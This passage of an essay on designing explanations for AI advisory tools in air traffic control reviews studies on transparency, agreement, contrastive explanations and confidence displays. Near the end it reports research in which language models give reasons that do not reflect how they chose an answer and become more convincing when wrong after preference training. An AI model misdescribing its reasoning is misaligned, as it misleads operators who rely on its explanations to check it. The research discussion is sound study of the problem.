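Transparency had no main effect on any measure in MAHALO. Where it seemed to matter, showing controllers more information tended to make them less favorable to the advice. Westin and colleagues think this was because the fuller displays showed the software's target separation.

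In the running example, a line pointing ten degrees left looks like an ordinary turn. If the text adds that the two aircraft will pass 11 miles apart, a controller who is comfortable with seven miles learns that the software is sending the aircraft farther out of its way than she would. She could then trim the turn to five degrees. The log would show a drop in acceptance, but the display was useful because it gave her a reason to change the turn that she could not have seen before.

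To check this explanation, the researchers split each country's controllers in half by how close their usual separation was to the optimized advisory's. In Italy's scenario B, with the fullest display, the closer half typically left the separation unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by 2.57 miles. There were 84 comparisons between the halves (seven measures, two scenarios in each country and three displays), of which about four would reach significance by chance. Eleven were significant, and in ten of those the controllers with the closer preference responded better to the advice. The measures overlap, so this pattern is only suggestive, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

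In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) set out the project's design guidelines and conclude that the greatest benefits came from advice that closely matched the controller's style and offered little transparency. They argue that the system does not need to be transparent as long as it is doing the right thing. That is reasonable if the aim is acceptance, but a controller who is responsible for the turn has to find out whether the system is doing the right thing, and she cannot tell that from a familiar-looking line.

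Another guideline has a similar weakness. It recommends showing an advisory before the operator has decided what to do, which probably makes the advice easier to accept but loses the independent judgment she would make by deciding first.

### Whether an adviser who copies you adds anything

Software that proposes only what the controller would have done anyway would tell her nothing new and would tend to repeat her mistakes, so it is fair to ask why she needs it. Cocchioni and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They warn that imitating individual controllers could make the whole system less efficient, and they recommend checking personalized advice against the same performance targets as any other advice.

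An advisory that copies the controller's own solution can still save her the work of building an instruction. In Sweden's scenario A, controllers responded faster to personal advisories than to group ones. She can also follow the results of a familiar maneuver more easily and step in sooner if it goes wrong. These benefits make her work easier, but an organization that wants better decisions needs something else.

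A more promising approach is to let the software optimize the solution while the controller adjusts a few parameters. Westin and colleagues suggest starting with the separation margin, because it best explained how controllers responded. Suppose the software looks for the smallest turn that satisfies the controller's margin. If she asks for seven miles, the northbound aircraft must turn just over five degrees left or about twelve degrees right, so the software proposes the left turn. If she asks for ten miles, it proposes about nine degrees left. The software could also propose a direction she had not considered.

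This would remove the disagreement that mattered most in MAHALO without copying the rest of her habits, but the project proposed it as future work and did not test it. An employer would have to limit the range of margins. A controller who asks for 15 miles in a busy sector pushes aircraft into her colleagues' traffic, and one who asks for exactly five leaves no room for a slow reply from the pilot. The margin would also have to be handed over cleanly when one controller replaces another during a conflict.

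A model of her style could also forecast when she will disagree. The software would propose the best solution it could find, and the model would predict whether she was likely to prefer something else. If so, the system could prepare a comparison of the two before she asked. The model could be fairly crude, since a wrong prediction would only give her a comparison she didn't need. Cocchioni and colleagues make the related point that a system should be able to explain itself if it goes against the operator's preferences.

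### When controllers say they want an explanation

Fennedy and colleagues presented their eight controllers with eleven reasons for wanting an explanation. For each reason, the controllers said whether they would accept the advisory, whether they would want an explanation, and what it should contain.

All eight participants would accept an advisory that matched their own assessment, and seven wanted no explanation for it. One of the seven said he already had an impression of what the explanation would be. The eighth wanted an explanation on request, for conflicts that left time to read it.

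Controllers were divided over whether they wanted an explanation in situations that resemble close calls, such as when they thought a turn alone would do, wanted to modify the advisory slightly, or were weighing its effect on the next sector. In each case, half wanted one, and the others did not or were undecided. One said that if he had rejected the advisory, he had no further use for the reasons. Another said that a controller who is already improving a solution can see what is wrong with it. Those who wanted an explanation thought the software might have detected something they had missed, or hoped to work out whose solution was better. One said that an explanation could change the decision completely.

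More controllers wanted explanations when the software's behavior was puzzling. Six of the eight wanted an explanation if the software gave different advice for two conflicts that looked alike, and six wanted one if they were trying to learn from the software. Two controllers said that such explanations would matter more after the shift than during it.

Participants most often wanted explanations for purposes other than choosing a turn. All eight wanted them when writing a report on what they had done, and seven wanted them when justifying a decision to a supervisor. But they ranked these among the least important of the eleven reasons, with median ranks of 9.25 and 9.5, while making sure that the advisory was safe had a median rank of 1.5. With so few participants, the differences in ranking could be due to chance.

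The controllers suggested that reports include visual playback, automatic transcripts and references to the relevant regulations. Some insisted that their own point of view should appear. Some also saw that the AI could write the account in a way that protected them, which should concern investigators. Software can record what it calculated and displayed, but it has no access to the controller's reasons for acting. If it writes those reasons for her afterwards, the report may describe a check she never made. A report should therefore keep the system's record separate from her own account.

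The eight controllers answered questions about an imagined system and had never worked with a real one. Only three were rated for en-route control. Their answers are better evidence of what controllers expect to find useful than of what would improve their decisions.

### Experiments with fuller displays

In ARTIMATION, another European project, participants tried three displays. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, recruited 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to start work in control centers. They watched a traffic recording for 45 seconds, studied a proposed solution for up to a minute and then drew the solution they would use. A genetic algorithm generated the proposals, improving a set of candidate solutions by repeatedly varying and combining the better ones.

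The simplest display, the black box, showed the proposed trajectories, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map added green areas where each aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would meet another. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and what the controller would have to do if she waited.

All 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it was clear and let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also preferred it, while three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. Overall, participants rated the black box more acceptable than the other two, and they understood its solutions better than the storyboard's.

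Controllers still want some information. The black box already gave them the miss distance, which a controller needs first to check a turn. The other displays mostly added material about how the algorithm had searched. The storyboard also showed an alternative and a deadline, which would help in a close call, but it showed them for every conflict, whether or not the participant was in doubt. In debriefings, participants generally said they would rather have such tools on demand.

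The debriefings also showed that experts compared the software's solution with their own and assumed that theirs was better until they found otherwise. Students gave both solutions equal weight and more often doubted themselves when the two differed. When both solutions are about equally good, a long explanation might therefore slow an experienced controller down and lead a new one to abandon a good plan. Most participants saw little use for the advice when only two aircraft were involved, as in the running example, and more when there were three or more.

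Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) later reported a better result for the heat map in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, which compared it with the black box. An index of mental workload, calculated from electrical brain activity, was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034). Participants were also more willing to use the tool (p = 0.048), though they did not expect it to improve their work any more than the black box would.

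The result on willingness is hard to reconcile with ARTIMATION's. The participants in the two papers match in number, sex, age range and occupation, so they are very probably the same people. Both papers combined the same two questions, on whether participants would like to use the tool and whether they liked its interface. Yet Hurter and colleagues found the black box significantly more acceptable than the heat map, while Cartocci and colleagues report the reverse. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither result is a good basis for choosing a display. The separate finding of lower workload could mean either that the heat map made the conflict clearer or that people examined the solution less closely.

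*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, reports a NASA experiment that measured how closely pilots checked a flight planner's advice. Twelve airline pilots used the planner to find alternative airports for six aircraft at a time, under time pressure. In one condition the planner only recommended an airport and runway. In another it added the chance of a successful landing on the first approach, such as 55%. In the third it also explained its recommendation.

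Pilots trusted the planner most when it gave its reasons and least when it gave only the recommendation, but they also checked most often when they had only the recommendation. They looked up the weather or the approach charts about 62% to 65% of the time with the bare recommendation, and 28% to 44% of the time with the fuller displays. For aircraft with a low-risk option, the share of cases in which they looked at other airports fell from 74% to about 38%. When the planner's option had a poor chance of landing, they still looked for a better one about three-quarters of the time.

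According to the paper's abstract, agreement with the planner also rose with transparency, but the results show no significant effect. Adding reasons to the percentage did not noticeably change how often pilots checked, either. Pilots seem to have used the number alone to decide where to focus their effort, which is sensible if the number is right. In this experiment the planner always recommended the best option by its own estimate of risk, so the study could not show what happens when a reassuring number is wrong. Explanations can make overreliance worse in that case.

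### Why agreement can mislead

Most of these studies treat agreement as needing no further thought, and the controllers mostly felt the same way. If two good judges independently reach the same answer, it is usually right, though how often depends on how many mistakes they share.

In the earlier example, the operator is right in 85% of cases and the AI in 90%. If they tend to fail on the same cases, both could be wrong in 6% of cases instead of 1.5%, even though each is as accurate as before.

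| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76.5% | 81% |
| Both wrong | 1.5% | 6% |
| They disagree | 22% | 13% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 98% | 93% |

The AI alone is right 90% of the time. If its errors and the operator's are independent, 98% of the answers they agree on are right (76.5 of every 78). If they share errors, 93% are right (81 of every 87). The operator's agreement therefore raises the chance that the AI's answer is right by eight points in the first case and only three in the second.

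The second system would also feel better to work with, because the operator and the AI disagree in 13% of cases instead of 22%. But the errors that neither of them notices rise from 15 in every 1,000 cases to 60. The operator will not catch these errors by handling disagreements carefully, because she and the AI agree in those cases.

Conformance pushes a system towards judging as its operator does. Software that copied the operator perfectly would be right 85% of the time, as she is, but it would also agree with her when she was wrong, so its agreement would be useless as a check. Agreement is also less useful if she sees the advisory before forming her own view, since she may simply have adopted it. Even people who decide first can give agreement too much weight, like the quiz teams that kept a wrong answer because one of their AIs had repeated it.

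In a control room, shared errors can easily come from shared data. If the speed of the northbound aircraft is out of date, the controller may be reading the same old figure that the software uses. Both then predict that the aircraft will reach the crossing first, and the software advises the same right turn that she would choose. An explanation that the aircraft will "pass in front with six miles to spare" would reinforce her mistake, because it relies on the same figure. A warning that the speed is two minutes old would give her a reason to ask the pilot for the current speed.

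An organization can estimate how reliable agreement is from the same past cases it uses to test for complementarity. In the earlier example of 1,000 past conflicts, both the controller and the AI were right in 850 and both were wrong in 20, so their agreed answers were right 97.7% of the time. The 20 shared failures are worth examining closely, because if most of them involve old speed data or one kind of weather, the display can warn of that condition whether or not the controller agrees with the advisory.

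### What to show, and when

When the controller and the software agree, the display should show little by default. The advisory, the predicted closest approach and a warning about any doubtful data are probably enough. The display should include the closest approach because MAHALO's controllers responded better to advisories whose separation was near the one they preferred, and the warning because a reassuring figure can lead people to check less, as it did with NASA's pilots.

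Some evidence supports showing facts about the situation before reasons for the advice. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) compared online participants who saw relevant information about a trajectory-planning task with others who saw a one-sentence explanation of the AI's choice. Both groups agreed with the AI equally often, but those who saw the task information relied on the AI less when it was wrong and were better at identifying the conditions in which it failed. The data on task information came from earlier experiments, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to these results.

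Further detail should be available on request. The controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' study suggested a "Why?" button that shows a short text or highlights the relevant traffic, and they wanted to be able to turn explanations off. For live traffic, a few keywords giving each aircraft and its heading would be enough. One controller preferred text over speech, which a busy controller can mishear.

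*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain, where an assistant proposes the order in which aircraft use the runway. The paper divides the information into four layers and assigns each a reading time.

| Layer | What the controller sees | Reading time |
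|---|---|---|
| 1 | An overview of expected arrivals and departures | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The new order and the main reason for a change | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps behind the change | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes, for review after the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

The controller hovers over an aircraft's number in the sequence to see the second layer and clicks on it to see the third. The designers tried several wordings for the second layer and chose the plainest, which gives the time the aircraft should use the runway. If the aircraft swaps places with another, the text also names that other aircraft. Early sessions with controllers, using simple prototypes, helped the designers remove unnecessary layers, but the designers did not measure in those sessions whether the layers improve decisions.

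The reading times help determine which layers fit a given conflict. A controller with eight minutes left has time to read the third layer, but with two minutes left, even ten seconds of reading takes a noticeable share of her time, and the system should not prompt her to open anything longer.

When the call is close, the most helpful display would set the consequences of the advisory and of her own plan side by side, since reasons for the advisory do not tell her how the two compare. For the northbound aircraft, it might look like this, assuming that the aircraft holds its new heading until it has passed the crossing and then returns to its route at the same angle.

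| | Her plan: 5° left | Advisory: 10° left |
|---|---|---|
| Closest approach | 6.9 miles | 11.0 miles |
| Extra distance flown | 0.5 miles | 2.1 miles |
| Still works if given within | 3.8 minutes | 6 minutes |

She can read this table in a few seconds. Compared with her plan, the advisory adds about 12 seconds of flying time but gives four more miles of separation and two more minutes to act. Her plan is fine if the frequency is quiet, but the advisory is better if she has several other calls to make first, and she can see why. The table has to include the figures on which the advisory does worse, because otherwise she would see only reasons to accept the software's choice.

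To produce such a comparison, the software needs her plan as input. She could sketch her turn on the screen, or a model of her style could predict it. Solution space displays already let controllers explore alternatives without receiving a recommendation. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) reports that the Maastricht control center, which handles upper airspace over part of northwestern Europe, introduced one in 2024. The paper's own algorithm finds a conflict-free route in about three thousandths of a second on average, fast enough to update the display while a controller drags a route across the screen. The researchers have not yet tested it with controllers, and they note that people using such displays often fail to find the most efficient solution. Adding the software's proposal to the display as another option might help.

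If the operator's plan and the AI's differ by less than an agreed amount, the display should mark both as acceptable and keep hers. She will have to watch the aircraft through the maneuver either way, and she already knows how her own plan should unfold.

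## Designing explanations for when the AI appears to be wrong

Suppose the controller plans to turn the northbound aircraft five degrees left, and the software advises ten degrees right. One of them may have made a mistake. But the software may have data on traffic she has not noticed, or she may have heard from the pilot about weather the software cannot detect. Or their goals may differ, since the software may be minimizing extra distance while she is trying to avoid burdening the next sector. At first she cannot tell which explanation is right, because she sees only an advisory she did not expect.

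An explanation helps if it lets her find out which of these is true before the aircraft get too close, but most explanations only justify the advice.

### Finding out why the advice is surprising

She can work through the possibilities in a fixed order:

1. Check the inputs. Do the positions, speeds and weather behind the advisory match what she knows, and how old are they?
2. Check the aim and the limits. What is the software trying to achieve, and which restrictions does it take into account?
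3. Compare the predicted consequences of the advisory and of her own plan, using the corrected inputs.
4. Choose one of the two, or something better that the comparison has revealed.
5. If time runs out first, fall back on an action that is safe whoever is right.

In this invented case, the advisory comes with a predicted closest approach of 8.7 miles. The display shows that the software used a three-minute-old speed report of 510 knots for the northbound aircraft. She remembers the pilot saying he was slowing down for turbulence, and he confirms that he is now at 480 knots. The software's aim is the smallest turn, in steps of five degrees, that keeps the aircraft seven miles apart. No weather or closed airspace affects either side, so a difference in aims does not explain the software's choice of direction. She then compares the options at both speeds.

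| Turn by the northbound aircraft | Closest approach at 510 knots | Closest approach at 480 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 5° left (her plan) | 4.3 miles | 6.9 miles |
| 10° left | 8.6 miles | 11.0 miles |
| 10° right (the advisory) | 8.7 miles | 5.3 miles |

At 510 knots, the two ten-degree turns are almost equally good, and the software recommended the right turn because it gives a tenth of a mile more separation. At 480 knots, the right turn is barely legal, and a half-minute delay would reduce the separation to 4.8 miles. She rejects the advisory and turns the aircraft left.

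If the pilot had not slowed down, her own plan would have been the dangerous one, with a closest approach of 4.3 miles, and the advisory would have surprised her just as much.

If the pilot does not answer, she can fall back on a turn of ten degrees left, which works at either speed, so she does not have to know who was right. Even if the turn begins a minute late, the aircraft stay at least 7.5 miles apart. The detour may be longer than necessary.

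Other disagreements would show up at other steps. If she missed a third aircraft climbing from an airport to the west and the software allowed for it, the comparison should show her that her left turn would pass too close to it. If the inputs match and both plans are safe, the software's plan probably serves a different aim from hers. Then nobody has made a mistake, and she has to decide which aim matters more.

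The checks might take 40 seconds, which she can easily spare with eight minutes left. If she has only two minutes, they would take a third of her time, so she might spend 15 seconds checking the inputs and then use the fall-back.

### Explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong advice

Many researchers expected explanations to expose bad advice, because a wrong answer should come with a poor reason. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 online workers, though many did not pass the screening questions. About 100 people in each group judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test.

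In earlier studies the AI had usually been far more accurate than the participants, so an explanation that merely persuaded people to follow it would have looked helpful. Bansal and colleagues chose items on which the AI and the participants were about equally accurate. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument.

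On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%, and explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either. But these averages don't show that on beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

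Those experiments used language models that are now very old, but Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found much the same with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, they asked 240 people with experience of buying used cars whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. The model judged each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. All participants saw the combined advice, and half also saw the two separate judgments. Within each of these two groups, half saw written reasons.

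The researchers selected the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate judgments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but people treated it as if it were.

| The two separate judgments | Accepted right advice, judgments hidden | Accepted right advice, judgments shown | Rejected wrong advice, judgments hidden | Rejected wrong advice, judgments shown |
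|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Written reasons raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw everything made the right decision 66.9% of the time, the best result of any group, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all the advice.

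Participants can't fairly be blamed for ignoring disagreement between the two judgments, since in this experiment it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. In a working system, disagreement might well predict errors. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate judgments only when they conflict and telling people what the conflict means for reliability, but they have not tested this.

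The finding about agreement matters more for air traffic control. If a radar-based prediction and a flight-plan-based prediction both use the old speed of 510 knots, their agreement adds no evidence that either is right, yet the controller would probably find it reassuring.

### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), the leading account of why explanations often fail, argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check the AI's answer. Highlighting the words that influenced an AI's verdict on a review shows how the AI reached it, but the reader still has to judge the whole review. By contrast, if the AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall.

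Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. Explanations helped people and AI together do better than either alone in only five of them, and in all five the explanation let people check the answer. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when the results were already known.

Their account also implies that an explanation can be easy to check without showing what the person needs to know. If a maze has three exits and the AI says which is nearest, drawing the path to that exit proves only that the path exists. To check that it is the shortest, a person needs the paths to all three. Similarly, a predicted miss distance can show a controller that a right turn is safe, but not that it is better than her left turn.

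In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 people to test whether the effort required affects how people use AI advice. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They could trust the advice, check it or solve the maze themselves. The researchers predicted that people would check more often when checking saved more effort or when a right answer was worth more.

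The results mostly matched the prediction. Highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance in 50-by-50 mazes, but not in 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes, where solving the maze was about as easy as checking the path. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow than a highlighted path. People who got them overrelied more than people who saw the path, and about as much as people who got no explanation. Raising the bonus for each right answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

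When the display changed the color of the path where it went through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. This shows how well people can do when an error is obvious, but software that could mark its own error this way would not need to give the wrong advice. In every version of the experiment, a wrong answer also came with a path that visibly broke the rules. An advisory computed from an old speed contains no such flaw, because every step of the calculation is correct.

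Later evidence suggests that the theory needs refining. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from news articles about science. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation by a language model. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's reported average acceptance and accuracy.

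| What people could see | Time per answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | About 26% | About 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | About 19% | About 16% |
| Language model's explanation | 25 seconds | About 60% | About 2% |

The explanation was the quickest to use, but people who had it missed most of the errors. It saved effort by giving them a second opinion to accept, while the paragraphs helped them check the answer against the relevant part of the original. The explanation was also biased because the researchers had instructed the language model to justify each answer, though it sometimes contradicted a wrong one anyway. However, people who saw the paragraphs rejected more right answers, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes lacked the information needed to confirm them.

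A designer should therefore ask what the operator can compare the explanation with. If it gives the speed used to predict when the northbound aircraft will reach the crossing, she can compare that with the aircraft's current speed. Saying only that the aircraft will get there first restates the prediction.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a 2026 review, supports this distinction between reasons and evidence. It describes an experiment in which a language model's explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Overreliance was lower when the model provided links to sources or when its explanations of wrong answers contained inconsistencies.

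### "Why not my plan?"

When advice surprises an operator, she usually wants to know why the system recommended it over the option she had in mind. A contrastive explanation tells her by describing only the differences between the two options. It can be shorter than a full justification, and it covers the point of disagreement.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 628 people. Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters with different goals and abilities. They did five cases alone, then 14 with an AI that was right in ten of them, then five more alone. To produce the contrastive explanations, the researchers trained a model on other people's answers to predict what a typical person would choose. Before the participant had chosen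 anything, the AI could then explain why it recommended, say, running rather than Pilates.

People who saw these contrasts did better on the final unaided cases than people who saw ordinary justifications. While using the AI, the two groups had similar accuracy and overreliance. A second version asked participants for their own choice and then contrasted it with the AI's. This made no clear difference to accuracy or learning, but it made participants feel less competent and less in control. Contrastive explanations therefore seem to be a good way to teach people a task, but there is less evidence that they help people catch the AI's errors.

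The experiment's design may be one reason. In the four cases where the AI was wrong, it recommended one mistake that people often make and contrasted it with another, so even a careful reader of the comparison would not have found the right answer there.

The same thing can happen to the controller in a more dangerous form. If the software uses the old speed to compare her plan with the advisory, the display will show 4.3 miles for her turn and 8.7 for the advisory. The contrast is clear and relevant, but it makes the advisory look better even though her plan is the better one.

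One remedy is to show what the difference depends on. Her five-degree turn leaves less than five miles of separation only if the northbound aircraft is flying faster than about 500 knots. That statement is true whichever speed is current, and from it she knows to check the speed. The software can find such thresholds by varying each doubtful input until the preferred action changes or becomes unsafe.

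### Evidence for and against each option

A more radical design makes no recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes "evaluative AI". The operator considers the options, and the system provides evidence for and against each one she asks about. For the five-degree left turn, it might list the short detour in favor and the 500-knot limit against. It would give her the same kind of list for the right turn.

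Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version using a measure called the weight of evidence. The weight of a fact is the logarithm of the ratio of the fact's probability if a hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it.

Take the hypothesis that the northbound aircraft has slowed to 480 knots, again with invented numbers. Suppose pilots report turbulence in 60% of cases where an aircraft has slowed and 15% where it has not. The ratio is 4, so in base-2 logarithms a turbulence report has a weight of +2. Suppose a three-minute-old reading of 510 knots occurs in 30% of cases where the aircraft has since slowed and 90% where it has not. That ratio is one third, for a weight of −1.6. If the two facts are independent both when the aircraft has slowed and when it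 has not, the weights add up to +0.4, which is too little to settle whether it has slowed. The controller should ask the pilot or choose the turn that works at both speeds.

In their experiments, people who received evidence of this kind decided more accurately and relied less on the AI than people who received recommendations or only explanations. They also rejected slightly more good advice than the group with recommendations. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) notes that they did not take longer to make these better decisions. However, its own experiment found no significant improvement in decisions, and participants made little use of the evidence. That experiment added a group without any AI and a group with both recommendations and evidence.

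Evaluative AI removes the answer that people might accept without thinking, but it can't make them read the evidence. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and suits decisions where the person has time to explore. Miller also accepts that recommendations may work better when people have to make very many decisions. A controller could find evidence on each option valuable when planning a reroute an hour ahead, but would have little use for it with two minutes left.

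### Confidence displays and calibration

A confidence figure can show the operator where to look, though it does not explain the advice. Suppose a system is calibrated, so that its figures match how often it is right, and it marks 900 advisories at 98% and another 100 at 60%. It will make 18 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. An operator who examines only the second group, a tenth of the advisories, will see 40 of the 58 errors.

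Bansal and colleagues' experiment was close to this situation. The AI made eight errors on each set of 50 reviews, and seven were among the 25 on which it was least confident. This may be why people did so well when they saw only its answer and confidence. But every group with AI help saw the confidence figure, so the experiment does not show how much that figure helped.

The AI's original confidence scores were poorly calibrated, as is common with neural networks. The researchers corrected them by comparing the scores with the AI's actual accuracy on a separate set of cases and adjusting each score to match, without changing their order. An air traffic system would need the same correction, based on past conflicts, and someone would have to repeat it when the traffic or the software changed. Otherwise the display could show 98% confidence for a kind of advisory that is right only 80% of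 the time.

An operator can learn from the AI's low confidence that she should be careful, but not what she should do. Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive display, which added an argument for the AI's second choice when its confidence was low. People agreed less often with the low-confidence answers, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. To benefit, they had to find the right answer after rejecting the AI's and catch the rare errors it made with high confidence.

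High confidence can also be misleading when the error is in the data. In the crossing example, the software might calculate a 97% chance that the right turn will keep the aircraft at least seven miles apart. That calculation assumes the speed of 510 knots is correct and doesn't account for the chance that it is out of date.

Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming*, distinguish uncertainty from missing information, which an operator may be able to supply, from uncertainty due to chance. A controller who sees "60%, speed report old" therefore knows to seek a newer report, whereas "60%" alone could equally reflect unpredictable winds.

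### Warnings that a case lies outside the tested range

Some errors happen because a situation is unlike those the system was tested on. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works well but goes wrong in snow. Experienced photographers recognize the problem and set the exposure themselves. An out-of-range warning would alert people who have less experience or no time to think about it.

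To warn the operator about unfamiliar cases, the developer records the conditions covered in testing, such as wind speeds, aircraft types and the number of aircraft in a conflict. During use, the software compares each new case with that record. It should check combinations as well as single values, because testing may have covered strong winds and three-aircraft conflicts separately but not together. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, the system should have this kind of monitoring and inform the operator when its inputs go outside the limits.

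The evidence that such warnings improve decisions is mostly indirect. Mishra and colleagues observe that the methods that have helped people tell right advice from wrong gave them information about reliability, such as how likely the advice was to be correct or where the AI tends to fail. An out-of-range warning gives this kind of information, but its value depends on how many errors occur outside the range.

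Suppose 20 of 1,000 advisories are outside the tested range, and the system is wrong in 20% of those but only 1% of the rest. It will make four errors outside the range and about ten inside. The out-of-range warning will appear on only four of the roughly 14 errors, and 16 of the 20 advisories that carry it will be right. The designer should therefore word the warning as a prompt to check the advice, and should not train the controller to reject every advisory that carries it. The controller also should not treat the absence of a warning as a sign that the advice is sound.

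In the crossing example, no out-of-range warning would appear, because 510 knots is an ordinary speed for an airliner, so old data needs its own warning. The two warnings should look different, since the controller can often fix old data by asking the pilot, but she can't fix a lack of testing.

### Fluent explanations that do not reflect how the advice arose

Language models can now turn any advisory into a clear paragraph of reasons, but those reasons may have little to do with how the system chose the action. Sometimes a separate model writes the paragraph afterwards, without access to the original calculation. A model can also misdescribe its own reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when A was wrong,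 but gave other reasons for their answers.

Good writing can also make errors harder to catch. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model's reasons help a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Other language models did most of the judging, after a study with 19 students showed that the models' verdicts agreed moderately with people's. Those students judged mathematical answers correctly 83.6% of the time without the reasons and 80.9% with them.

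Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to give reasons that were less useful for this purpose, especially on wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues also followed one small model through its training. On one set of arithmetic problems, they looked at wrong answers that the judges had accepted before seeing any reasons. After seeing the reasons, the judges caught 71.7% of these errors, but only 60.2% once the model had been trained further to produce responses that people prefer. Rewording the reasons to express the right degree of confidence did not help. Comparing the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem and pointing out where they conflicted did help in mathematics.

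Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation need not be faithful to the system's reasoning as long as it lets the person check the answer. The predicted miss distance does this, because the controller can verify it however the software found the turn. But faithfulness matters when she is trying to learn the software's objective. If a language model writes that the right turn "keeps the aircraft clear of the military area", she can confirm that there is a military area to the left, but not that it affected the choice. She may conclude that the software has information she lacks, and abandon a good plan.

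It is safer to let the planning software supply the content and the language model only the wording. Buçinca and colleagues did roughly this. Their models chose the exercise, the alternative and the differences between them, and GPT-4 turned these into sentences, adding some general knowledge. One of the researchers still reviewed the text for invented facts. Nobody can do that while two aircraft converge, so for live traffic a fixed template filled with the planner's figures would be better.

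### The case for no explanation under time pressure

All these designs require the operator to read something when she may not have time. One could argue that with only a minute or two left, the display should give no explanation, or that she should follow a simple rule of rejecting any advice that surprises her.

The case against explanations is fairly strong. Fennedy and colleagues, citing earlier air traffic studies, note that controllers often prefer to do without them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured how well people distinguish right advice from wrong. It classed the effect of the methods tested as positive in seven, negative in five and unclear or absent in six. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so licensed controllers might do better, but this evidence gives no reason to expect an explanation to help enough to justify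 the seconds it takes.

The rule to reject surprising advice is harder to defend. In the earlier example, where the operator is right in 85% of cases and the AI in 90%, the AI is right in most of their disagreements. An operator who always rejected advice that differed from her own answer would still be right in only 85% of cases. The rule makes sense only if she is right more often than the AI when they disagree, or if following wrong advice does much more harm than ignoring right advice.

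Pilots follow the opposite rule for collision avoidance. They must obey a TCAS command even when it contradicts the air traffic controller's instruction. A simple rule can therefore make sense when time is short, but it doesn't have to be a rule to reject the system's advice.

Fok and Weld describe a more selective rule, which depends on the errors a system tends to make. If the system rarely raises a false alarm, people can accept its alarms and check only the cases it marks as clear. A controller could act on a predicted conflict at once, since an unnecessary turn usually does little harm as long as the new path is clear. But she would never rely on a "no conflict" prediction for two aircraft that seem to her to be close together.

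When an advisory surprises her and she has no time to investigate, using the fall-back from the worked example is better than automatically rejecting the advisory, because her own plan may be the unsafe one. The software can search for a fall-back in advance by testing each option against the plausible range of speeds. When less than two minutes remain, the display could show only the advisory, the fall-back beside it, and the age of the data. She can read the reasons after the aircraft have passed.

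## Testing the operator and the AI together before use

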